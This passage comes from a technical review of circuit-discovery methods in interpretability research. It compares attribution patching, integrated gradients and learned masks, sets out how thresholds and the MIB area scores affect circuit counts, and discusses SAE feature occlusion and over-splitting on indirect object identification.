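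Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways. It computes the softmax gradient as if attention were spread over more tokens, so that the contributions of similar tokens no longer cancel. It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. It also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if the quantities are $4x$ and $5x$ and $x$ is 3, their product is 180. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 360, twice the actual fall.

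GIM estimates what happens when several interacting parts change together. This can reveal components that single patches miss, but it may also give high scores to two redundant components when one would be enough, so a count based on its ranking could be too high.

A learned mask deals with interactions by choosing all the units together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem over the model's connections. For features, one could give each a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and patch the stream as

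$$x' = x + \sum_j s_j \left(c_{\text{target},j} - c_{\text{base},j}\right) f_j.$$

Gradient descent would then adjust the weights to minimise the KL divergence from the target plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_j s_j$. In the example with A, B and C, B improves the result only slightly once A and C are included, so a large enough penalty would remove it.

Training usually takes many steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The result depends on $\lambda$ and on the starting weights, and gradient descent may not find the smallest set. The researcher also has to round the weights to 0 or 1 before counting, then check that the rounded set still reaches the target.

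### How well the estimates match exact patching

Zhang and Wang compared several estimates with exact patching on the five components with the largest true effects in each task. They expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Most of the components were attention heads, and the score was the log-probability of the right answer.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Same, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
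|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive | 30.6% |

Splitting the correction into five steps worked about as well as integrated gradients. On the Llama model, Zhang and Wang estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days for one task if each head followed its own path. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single second-order step overshot and made the estimates worse. For factual recall in Gemma, even the best method had an error of about 40%, so none of these estimates can replace exact patching in every case.

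The errors come mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. Zhang and Wang found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own nonlinear function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. They therefore correct the estimates whose second-order term is large relative to the original estimate. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only these estimates gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

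A large estimation error can keep an important component out of a small set. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, part of the IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th. Someone who kept only the top ten heads by either estimate would have missed it.

Attribution patching seems to work much better on dictionary features. Zhang and Wang tested SAE features at two layers of GPT-2 Small on IOI, with about 2,500 features that had a measurable effect at each layer. The correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.9999 at one layer and 0.9996 at the other. When they patched the whole residual stream in the same model, the median error of attribution patching was 42%. This is probably because patching one feature moves the stream much less than replacing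 all of it, and the leading part of the error grows with the square of the distance moved. Even with such high correlations, there could be errors among the many features with tiny effects, but those features matter less when the count is small.

These figures are for features patched one at a time. When two features are patched together, the second-order expansion has an extra term, $\delta_A^{T} H \delta_B$, that is in neither individual effect. In the example with A and B, the joint effect is 4 less than the sum of the individual effects, and even perfectly accurate individual scores would still produce a set of three. For SAE features, overlap therefore probably inflates counts more than the gradient estimate does.

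Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also note that low error on individual effects does not imply that a set of components will work together. Because many components' estimation errors have the same sign on a single prompt, their method patches a small sample exactly and adds the sample's median error to all the unchecked estimates. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

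Adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate can lower the error without improving a ranking, because those estimates stay in the same order. A separate correction for each component, based on measurements from earlier prompts, can change the order. Zhang and colleagues used this version to cut the error of average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

### Results on complete circuits

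A method's accuracy on single components may be a poor guide to how well it finds whole circuits. In Zhang and Wang's tests, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Yet Edin and colleagues report that it found better circuits on the MIB benchmark, averaging 2.13 against 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. That score combines faithfulness across several circuit sizes and is higher when circuits leave out harmful components. On a second score, which measures how closely circuits match the full model, GIM was about as good as integrated gradients.

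The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a community competition, used the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The methods scored connections between components or whole paths through the model. The results below use the score that rewards leaving out harmful components, where higher is better.

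| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients on the inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Scores for whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Stable signs and integer programming | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Learned mask, started from integrated gradients | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
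| Average of three gradient estimates and the mask | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Exact patching did better than integrated gradients on GPT-2 but worse on both Qwen tasks, although it measures each individual effect without error. It may have done worse there because integrated gradients on the inputs changes many components together along its path, and so picks up some interactions that single patches miss. The averaged method did best on all three combinations of model and task, but its team entered it only for these three.

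The team that used integer programming first discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training sentences. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive effects, and chose the circuit by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding connections greedily. Their circuits were often among the closest to the full model. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, their average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients and 0.09 for attribution patching.

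Discarding features whose scores change sign between samples of sentences would also be easy with a dictionary, since it needs only estimates from several samples. Integer programming is less useful there, because a flat list has no connections to keep consistent and, if the scores add, the best set of ten features is the ten with the highest scores.

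## Turning the results into a count

After a search ranks the features, a researcher can patch progressively more of them, plot the effect against the number patched, and read the count from the curve. Different ways of reading the curve can favour different bases, and the count also depends on what the researcher treats as one unit.

### Thresholds, areas and frontiers

Suppose three methods rank the same 1,000 units of a model. A researcher keeps the top-ranked units, ablates the rest, and measures faithfulness (where 1 is the full model's score) at four sizes:

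| Units kept | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Method A does well with very few units but then stops improving. Method B does poorly at first but recovers the full behaviour with half of the units. Method C matches Method B except at 500 units, where it leaves out some harmful units and scores higher than the full model.

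The most direct summary is the first size at which the curve reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$k_\tau = \min\{k : f(C_k) \ge \tau\},$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the top $k$ units. (If the measure is the KL divergence from a target, the curve has to fall to the threshold instead.) At a threshold of 80%, A needs 100 units and B needs 500. At 95%, A needs all 1,000 and B still needs 500. This summary is an actual number of units, but it depends on a single point of the curve. It is also only as precise as the list of sizes: B reaches 80% somewhere between 101 and 500 units.

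The area under the curve averages the effect over all sizes, so it needs no threshold, but it does require choosing a scale for the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, B has a slightly larger area than A. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 10 to 100 units is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000, and A has a clearly larger area than B.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
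| First size to reach 80% | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| First size to reach 95% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Area under the curve, linear axis | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Area between the curve and 1, linear axis | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Average height, logarithmic axis | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

A researcher can also report the whole trade-off between size and faithfulness. One method then beats another only if it is at least as faithful at every size and more faithful at some size. Neither A nor B beats the other, because their curves cross. The Pareto frontier consists of the results that no other result beats on both size and faithfulness. For A and B, these are A's circuits of 10 and 100 units and B's circuit of 500. The frontier loses no information, but it may not show which method is better.

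Comparing frontiers still requires deciding how to treat overshooting, since C's 500-unit circuit scores higher than B's but is further from the full model. *Query Circuits* (2025) scores circuits at each size by their distance from perfect faithfulness, clipped and reversed so that higher is better, and compares methods by the resulting frontiers.

### MIB's two area scores

Mueller and colleagues wanted the scores in their benchmark, MIB, not to depend on a threshold. They also noticed that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes, to find the components that help with a task and to find every component that affects it, including harmful ones. They therefore defined two scores. If $C_k$ is a circuit with at most a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, then

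$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both areas by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections) and applying the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines.

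If faithfulness never exceeds 1, CPR and CMD add up to almost exactly 1 and rank methods the same way. If it does exceed 1, the rankings can differ, as in the invented example, where method C has the best CPR and the worst CMD.

Real scores can differ far more. On IOI in Gemma-2, integrated gradients on the inputs had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits could have both scores, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 means an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR from the connections with the highest attribution scores, and those for CMD from the connections with the largest absolute scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) notes that ranking by absolute score can select too many connections with negative scores, which lowers faithfulness.

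A method's rank can therefore depend on the score used. In Arad and colleagues' results for IOI in GPT-2, the average of several methods beat integer programming on CPR but did slightly worse on CMD (0.03 against 0.02).

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Half of the linear axis covers circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections, and less than 1% of it covers circuits with under 1% of them. Even if a ranking's circuits recovered nothing until they included every connection, its CPR would be 0.25, because the trapezoidal rule assumes a straight line from 0 at half the connections to 1 at all of them. Random rankings scored between 0.25 and 0.32.

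A linear axis is a poor fit for the question of how few units are enough. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that it gives circuits of 1% to 2% the same weight as circuits of 50% to 51%, although nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by 50%. They show two curves for subject-verb agreement in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. One rises early, and the other rises late and overshoots. They propose a logarithmic score, the circuit recognition score, which favours the early curve, whereas CPR and CMD both favour the late one.

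### What counts as one unit

Two researchers can make the same edit and still report different counts. Cunningham and colleagues count a feature once however many token positions it changes, while Arora and colleagues count a unit once for each position. The example sentence about Alice and Bob has 15 tokens, so a set of ten features could count as 10 under the first method and up to 150 under the second. Treating positions separately also gives the search more freedom, since it can patch a feature only where it helps.

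The number of layers patched affects the count for a similar reason. The residual stream carries information forward, so a name that enters it in layer 5 may still be there in layer 11, and the dictionary for each layer from 5 to 11 may have its own feature for that name. Patching one layer would then take one feature, while a circuit that covers the whole model might list seven. Cunningham and colleagues patch one layer at a time, whereas Arora and colleagues build circuits from units in all layers.

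A count can also refer to nodes, such as heads or features, or to edges, the connections between them. Mueller and colleagues convert everything into edges so that they can compare the two:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}.$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of output dimensions of component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of dimensions in the circuit. A whole node counts as all its outgoing edges. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps 192 of its 768 output dimensions, the head counts as 200 × 192/768 = 50 edges.

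Under this rule, node circuits count as large. A single whole component can exceed the smallest size that MIB allows, so Mueller and colleagues ranked individual output dimensions instead. On IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching still had a CMD of 0.38 with these units, compared with 0.03 with edges. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because each node adds so many edges. Someone who plans to inspect every component in a circuit may care more about the number of components, which can be large even when the circuit has few edges. GPT-2 Small has only 156 heads and MLPs, and a circuit of 1,000 edges could include all of them.

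Finally, a set of features can be chosen for one sentence or for many. If the sentences contain different names, a single set that works for all of them may need features for every name, even if each sentence uses only a few.

### Patching units in or keeping them

Cunningham and colleagues copy target values into a base run. Arora and colleagues instead keep a set of units and replace the values of all the others with their averages. The resulting counts can differ even when the units are the same.

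Suppose unit P determines unit Q, and Q determines the answer. Patching Q alone into the base run produces the target answer, so the count is 1. If the researcher instead starts from the target run, keeps Q and returns P to its base value, the model recomputes Q from that value and gives the base answer. The researcher has to keep both units, so the count is 2. The count of units kept therefore includes the steps that lead to a late bottleneck, while the count of units patched in can include the bottleneck alone.

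The two procedures give identical outputs if the units describe the residual stream at a single layer and every token position, and the ablated units take their values from the base run. Both procedures then produce the same stream at that layer, with target values for the chosen units and base values for the rest, and everything after that layer depends only on the stream.

With SAE features, the reconstruction error must also come from the same run. The patch formula keeps the base run's error, but ablating features in the target run keeps the target's error unless the researcher replaces that too. With units from an MLP's output, the procedures can disagree even within one layer, because part of the residual stream bypasses the MLP and comes from the base run in one procedure and the target run in the other. Mean ablation also breaks the agreement, since the average usually differs from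 the base value.

A researcher can also start with the intact model and count how many units they must patch out to stop the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the share of the effect lost "kill". It equals 1 minus the completeness score if both use the same replacement values. As the AND and OR circuits showed, removing a small set of units may not stop a behaviour even if that set can restore it.

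### Edit magnitude

Cunningham and colleagues report the edit magnitude alongside the number of features. The edit magnitude is the length of the change to the stream, $\lVert x' - x \rVert$. They plot its average against the KL divergence from the target, which gives a second frontier, between the size of the edit and how closely the output matches the target.

The magnitude of an edit does not depend on how the researcher counts units, so it is the same whether a feature at 15 positions counts as one unit or 15. It can also show that an edit is large even when the count is small. For example, patching one feature with a change of length 4 moves the stream further than patching ten features with perpendicular changes of length 1, which add up to a change of length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

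Principal components are perpendicular, so patching each further component makes the edit longer, until the edit equals the full difference between the two streams. Patching more dictionary features can make the edit shorter, because their directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "Bob" and "Vanessa" have a dot product of 0.8, perhaps because both features mark a first name. Adding 4 along "Vanessa" or subtracting 4 along "Bob" changes the stream by a length of 4. Doing both changes it by only about 2.5, because the shared part cancels.

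Two edits of the same length can change the output by very different amounts, because models are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### How the threshold changed a comparison

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026), a single-author preprint, compared circuits in two versions of GPT-2 Small and found that which version had the smaller circuit depended on the threshold.

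Both versions started from the released model and trained on the same further billion tokens. One trained in the standard way, while the other trained partly against an attack that shifted the token vectors, within a limit, to increase the model's prediction error. This adversarial training made the model more robust, as the attack raised its error by 0.36 nats, compared with 1.64 for the standard model. Both models still preferred the right name on more than 99% of 1,000 IOI prompts, so a difference in their circuits would not simply reflect a difference in ability.

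Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections among the heads and MLPs with integrated gradients. On 200 prompts, he kept the top $k$ and gave all other connections the values they take when the two names swap places. The first size to reach each level of faithfulness was:

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
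| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A researcher who chose a 70% threshold would conclude that adversarial training had made the circuit larger. At 85% there is no difference, and at 95% the adversarially trained model needs only an eighth as many edges as the standard model. Elimadi treats only circuits that reach 85% as faithful, and so sets aside the standard model's smaller circuit at 70% because both circuits are partial at that level. That is reasonable, but the 85% threshold is also a choice made by the researcher.

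The full curves make the difference look smaller:

| Edges kept | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

From 1,000 edges upwards, the two models are never more than 0.08 apart. The standard model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small change in the threshold can greatly change the number of edges it needs. The adversarially trained model's curve dips from 0.97 to 0.92 after 2,000 edges. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, this model would need 8,000 edges, and the gap would shrink from eightfold to twofold. The result at 90% would not change, although the tested sizes are so widely spaced that the true ratio there could be anywhere between about 2 and 8.

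Which model has the larger area under the faithfulness curve depends on whether the circuit-size axis is logarithmic or linear. On a logarithmic axis, Elimadi reports 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. Both are far below the maximum of about 10.4, which would require perfect faithfulness at every size, because circuits of up to 64 edges have negative faithfulness in both models. This is probably because ranking edges by the magnitude of their scores lets in harmful ones. The standard model's lead comes entirely from circuits of at most 512 edges. On a linear axis, the same measurements give about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one.

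The advantage at high thresholds recurred in other models. Four adversarially trained models, including the one in the tables, passed Elimadi's checks, and all of them needed at most 2,000 edges at both 90% and 95%. With training text from a different source, the standard model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while its adversarially trained counterpart needed 1,000 and 2,000. The advantage is therefore less likely to be an accident of one training run. But Elimadi used one set of prompts and did not resample it, so it is unclear how much the edge counts would change with other prompts. He also did not measure how much they vary between standard models trained with different random seeds.

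### Counting features by attribution

Elimadi also counted SAE features, and the adversarially trained model had the lower count at every threshold. He trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the residual stream of each model at one layer. He used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the logit difference, summed it over four token positions (the two mentions of the subject, the indirect object and the final word) and averaged it over prompts. Features active at any of these positions were candidates.

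| | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features holding 50% of attribution | 48 | 43 |
| Features holding 80% of attribution | 193 | 163 |
| Features holding 90% of attribution | 343 | 276 |

The order was the same for SAEs trained with two other random seeds. However, the standard model's 343 features are a slightly smaller share of its candidates (21%, against 23% for the adversarially trained model). The adversarially trained model has fewer active features, and its attribution is not concentrated in a smaller share of them.

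Elimadi ranked the features by the size of their estimated effects, ignoring the sign, and counted how many made up 90% of the total, which gave 343 and 276. Patching that many features would not necessarily transfer 90% of the behaviour, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose four features have effects of 5, 4, −3 and −2. Their sizes add up to 14, and the largest three make up only 12, or 86%, so the attribution count is 4. But if the effects add, patching all four has a combined effect of 4. Patching the first feature alone already exceeds that, so the patching count is 1.

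The count can also be too low. If several features only work together, as in an AND gate, their separate estimates may be close to zero, and a set with 90% of the attribution could leave out something the behaviour needs. The only way to check is to patch the set and read the output. Elimadi set the 100 highest-ranked features to zero one at a time, but he was measuring their side effects on the rest of the output, not how many are enough.

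## Counts on indirect object identification

Cunningham and colleagues counted features on indirect object identification (IOI) by patching several at once between two sentences that differed only in the indirect object.

### Dictionary features and principal components

They patched the residual stream of Pythia-410M at layer 11 of 24, numbered from 0, so about half of the model's computation comes after the patch. They trained the dictionaries on about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Nothing in this training emphasised IOI, so there is no special reason to expect the dictionaries to contain features that suit the task.

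Cunningham and colleagues used ACDC to order the features separately for each dictionary and for the principal components. They then patched progressively more features in that order and measured the KL divergence from the target at each step, averaged over 50 examples. This gave one curve for each way of dividing the residual stream. Patching one more feature usually, but not always, brought the output closer to the target.

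The sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches than PCA to reach a given divergence, and their edits changed the residual stream less. Cunningham and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of counts. They claim that dictionary features localise the behaviour more tightly than principal components, but they do not claim that a particular number of features is enough.

A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty ($\alpha = 0$) did not have this advantage over PCA. Learning directions from a large sample of activations is therefore not enough to outperform PCA, and the advantage seems to come from the sparsity penalty.

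Sparser dictionaries levelled off at a higher divergence, so which dictionary has the smallest count can depend on how low the divergence has to be. Suppose a very sparse dictionary reaches a divergence of 1 with 10 features but never gets below 0.8, while a less sparse one needs 30 features to reach 1 but can get down to 0.3. The sparser dictionary has the smaller count at a threshold of 1, but it has no count at a threshold of 0.5 because it never gets that low.

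An appendix plots the same measurements for layers 3, 7, 15, 19 and 23, as well as 11. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only the layer 11 result and do not comment on how the curves differ between layers. Counts from different layers would not mean quite the same thing, because a patch at layer 3 changes a name that later layers still have to find and copy, while a patch at layer 23, the last layer, acts almost directly on the output scores.

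### Limits of the comparison

The experiment covers one task and one model, and PCA may be a weak baseline. In a separate test of how interpretable the directions were, Cunningham and colleagues also included the stream's own coordinates, random directions and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose readings are as far as possible from a bell curve. ICA scored best of these alternatives. Dictionary features scored far higher than ICA in early layers but only about the same in layer 4. The patching test included neither ICA nor the coordinates, so it is unclear whether dictionary features would also need fewer patches than the best alternative.

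Cunningham and colleagues describe only one set of 50 examples, which they used to order the features, so they may have measured the divergence on the same examples. Suppose a unit has no effect on average but, on any particular 50 examples, seems to change the divergence by up to 0.01 in either direction. A search through thousands of such units will find many that seem to help. A dictionary with four times as many features as the stream has dimensions would offer 4,096 candidates, compared with 1,024 principal components, so a search would be likely to find more that seem to help by chance. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. The dictionary with no sparsity penalty still did badly, although it would have offered a similar number of candidates if it was about as large as the others.

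Using the same order for all 50 examples may also put the sparse dictionaries at a disadvantage, because a feature for "Vanessa" then adds to the count even on sentences where it is inactive. Principal components are less specific, so one component can help with many names. A typical sentence could need far fewer dictionary features than the curve suggests.

Finally, needing fewer patches than PCA does not make a count small. That takes some idea of how few features could possibly be enough.

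### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, provided such a standard for GPT-2 Small by building dictionaries from labelled sentences. They described each IOI sentence by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximated each activation as the average activation $\bar{a}$ plus one vector per attribute:

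$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}.$$

The vector for "Bob as indirect object" is the average activation over all sentences with that indirect object, minus the overall average. For example, suppose one number in the activation averages 5 over all sentences, 7 when the indirect object is Bob and 4 when it is Vanessa. The entries for that number are then 2 for Bob and −1 for Vanessa. Changing Bob to Vanessa means subtracting 2 and adding −1, which lowers the number by 3.

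With 216 names, such a dictionary has a little over 400 features, three of which are active at a time. Changing a name or the order of the names requires removing one feature and adding another, so the count is 2.

Makelov and colleagues built a separate dictionary for each kind of vector in the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, rather than working in the residual stream. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to. How well they match determines how much of each position's value goes into the head's output. The queries, keys, values and outputs each have 64 entries here. They fitted the dictionaries on 20,000 sentences and checked them on another 5,000.

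The revised version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports that describing a sentence by its first, second and third names approximated the model poorly. A richer description, with a separate feature for each name in each position, gave nearly the same reconstructions as the three original attributes and in effect reproduced those attributes. This is some evidence that the original attributes match what the circuit computes, although other good descriptions may exist.

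The features also account for how individual heads attend. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into products between pairs of features. In head 10.0, one of the name movers, most of these products were close to zero. The large ones included two that the known circuit predicts, one between subject features and one between position features. A third, which was new, was between indirect object features in the query and the key. It lowered the head's attention to the indirect object, so the head suppresses both names and relies on position to distinguish them.

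### Choosing and scoring the edits

An SAE's features come without labels, so Makelov and colleagues needed a way to choose which ones to change. They started from the features active in the base activation and those active in the target activation. The edit removes some of the first and adds some of the second:

$$a' = a_{\text{base}} - \sum_{i \in R} c_{\text{base},i}\, f_i + \sum_{i \in A} c_{\text{target},i}\, f_i.$$

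The sets $R$ and $A$ together may contain at most $k$ features, chosen to bring $a'$ as close as possible to $a_{\text{target}}$. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, so they used a greedy search.

This procedure differs from that of Cunningham and colleagues in two ways. It starts a new search for each sentence, so a feature that is useful only for "Vanessa" doesn't add to the count for other sentences. It also uses the distance between activations instead of the model's output. If the largest differences between two activations have little effect on the answer, the search will select the wrong features and the count will be too high. Makelov and colleagues chose this objective because it is intuitive and takes little compute, and they mention matching the logit difference as a natural alternative.

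They edited all the heads of a class at once, because changing one head often has little effect. They then compared the model's next word after the edit with the word it produces when they copy the true target activations into the same heads. Edit accuracy is the share of sentences on which the two words agree. Copying in the true activations sometimes leaves the answer unchanged, and doing nothing then counts as a correct edit. For changes to the subject's name, doing nothing scored so well in most places that the test could hardly distinguish good edits from bad ones.

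Accurate edits and a small count are still not enough to show that a dictionary has separated the attributes. With 216 names there are 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations of indirect object, subject and order. A dictionary with one feature for each combination could represent every activation with a single active feature, apart from variation unrelated to the three attributes. It could also make any edit by removing one feature and adding another, the same number of changes as the supervised dictionary. But each edit would replace the whole activation, and the dictionary would not have separated the name from anything else.

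Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the activation an edit removes. If $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction and $b$ its constant part, the weight of feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{(c_i f_i) \cdot (\hat{a} - b)}{\lVert \hat{a} - b \rVert^2}.$$

The weights of the active features add up to 1. If two perpendicular features contribute lengths of 3 and 4, their weights are 9/25 and 16/25, and removing the second removes 64% of the weight. In the dictionary of combinations, every edit removes a weight of 1. A good edit should remove about as much weight as the supervised edit of the same attribute. In the 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the three attributes from edited activations. After supervised edits, the classifiers mostly predicted the new value for the edited attribute and the old values for the others.

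### How the autoencoders compared

Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on IOI sentences and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. As a control, they trained a third group on IOI sentences but kept the feature directions at their random starting values. The table gives the results of the 2024 version.

| Dictionary | Features changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
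| Supervised | 2 | At least 80% agreement with the true activations |
| SAE trained on IOI | 2 to 6 | Could edit the order of the names, and the indirect object to a small extent |
| SAE trained on web text | Often 32 or more | Needed this many for a clear effect |
| SAE trained on IOI, random directions | 2 to 6 | Much worse than the ordinary IOI SAEs |

The most successful edits with IOI-trained SAEs removed more weight than the supervised edits, but they didn't replace everything. Edits with the web-text SAEs often removed nearly the whole reconstruction. Most of these SAEs had between 2 and 12 active features on ordinary text, so changing 32 may swap every active feature in the two activations, and even those edits sometimes failed.

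Makelov and colleagues also found that the SAEs with random directions and coefficients fitted to IOI did about as well as the web-text SAEs. The directions learned from web text therefore seem to have given no advantage over these random ones on this task.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained on general text, so this result bears on theirs, but it does not contradict it, because a dictionary can need fewer features than PCA and still need many more than two. Neither study included the other's baseline, and the two studies patched different parts of different models. The web-text SAEs were also not very well trained. Between 20% and 90% of their features were never or almost never active, and Makelov and colleagues say they did not search thoroughly for good training settings.

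The way an SAE divides up names may explain some of the extra features. In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary in which each feature stands for a small group of names and the groups overlap. Suppose the four features are for Alice or Bob, Bob or Carol, Carol or Dan, and Dan or Alice, so that each name is the sum of two features. Changing Bob to Carol takes one removal and one addition, because they share a feature, but changing Bob to Dan takes two of each. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs resemble this arrangement more than any other they considered. Such features can be useful for editing, but the number that must be changed rises with the number of groups each name belongs to.

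To control a model, a person would rather pick features by meaning than search for a new set on every sentence. Makelov and colleagues tested this approach by scoring how well each feature's activity matched a description such as "the indirect object is Bob". Precision is the share of the feature's active sentences that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting sentences on which it is active. The $F_1$ score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. For example, a feature active on 40 sentences, 30 of which are among the 50 with Bob as indirect object, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. With IOI-trained SAEs, editing the highest-scoring features was not much worse than searching. With web-text SAEs, this method also needed many features.

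### Feature occlusion

An edit also takes more features, or fails, if the dictionary has no feature for the thing being changed. Makelov and colleagues found such a gap in the queries of head 10.0. These queries contain both the indirect object's name and the subject's name, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs learned features for many indirect objects but very few subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

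To rule out a poor choice of settings, they trained SAEs with a wide range of sizes and sparsity penalties on 100,000 sentences. The table gives the share of names for which they found a feature with an $F_1$ score of at least 0.5.

| Sparsity penalty | Indirect objects, 1,024 features | Indirect objects, 8,192 features | Subjects, 1,024 features | Subjects, 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
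| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The subject features never covered more than 22 names, even in dictionaries with far more features than there are names.

The likely cause is a difference in length. In the supervised dictionary, the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect object's vector from the activations and trained new SAEs each time. The more they subtracted, the more subject features the SAEs learned. They also reproduced the effect with sums of random vectors of the same lengths, but in that case it weakened and eventually vanished as they lowered the required $F_1$ score.

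The SAE loss may explain why a modest difference in length could matter so much. When a feature of length $a$ is present on its own, the loss is $a^2$ if the dictionary lacks it and $\alpha a - \alpha^2/4$ if the dictionary includes it, a reduction of $(a - \alpha/2)^2$. With $\alpha = 2$, the reduction is 4 for a feature of length 3 but only 1 for a feature of length 2. Training therefore favours the longer feature much more strongly, regardless of how important each feature is for the model's answer.

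### Feature over-splitting

The SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names. This attribute has only two values, so two features would be enough, but the SAEs learned ten or more in the queries of head 10.0. Each feature was active on a small subset of the sentences with one order, and these subsets overlapped little and had no clear meaning.

SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different sentences, learned features that were more alike than chance would predict, which suggests that they had not merely fitted accidents of their training data. Makelov and colleagues also constructed a case in which splitting lowers the loss however much data there is. They took two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. Ideally, an SAE would have one feature for each cloud. But an SAE with 1,000 features, whose directions they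 drew at random from the same kind of clouds, had a lower loss than the best two-feature SAE at every sparsity penalty they compared.

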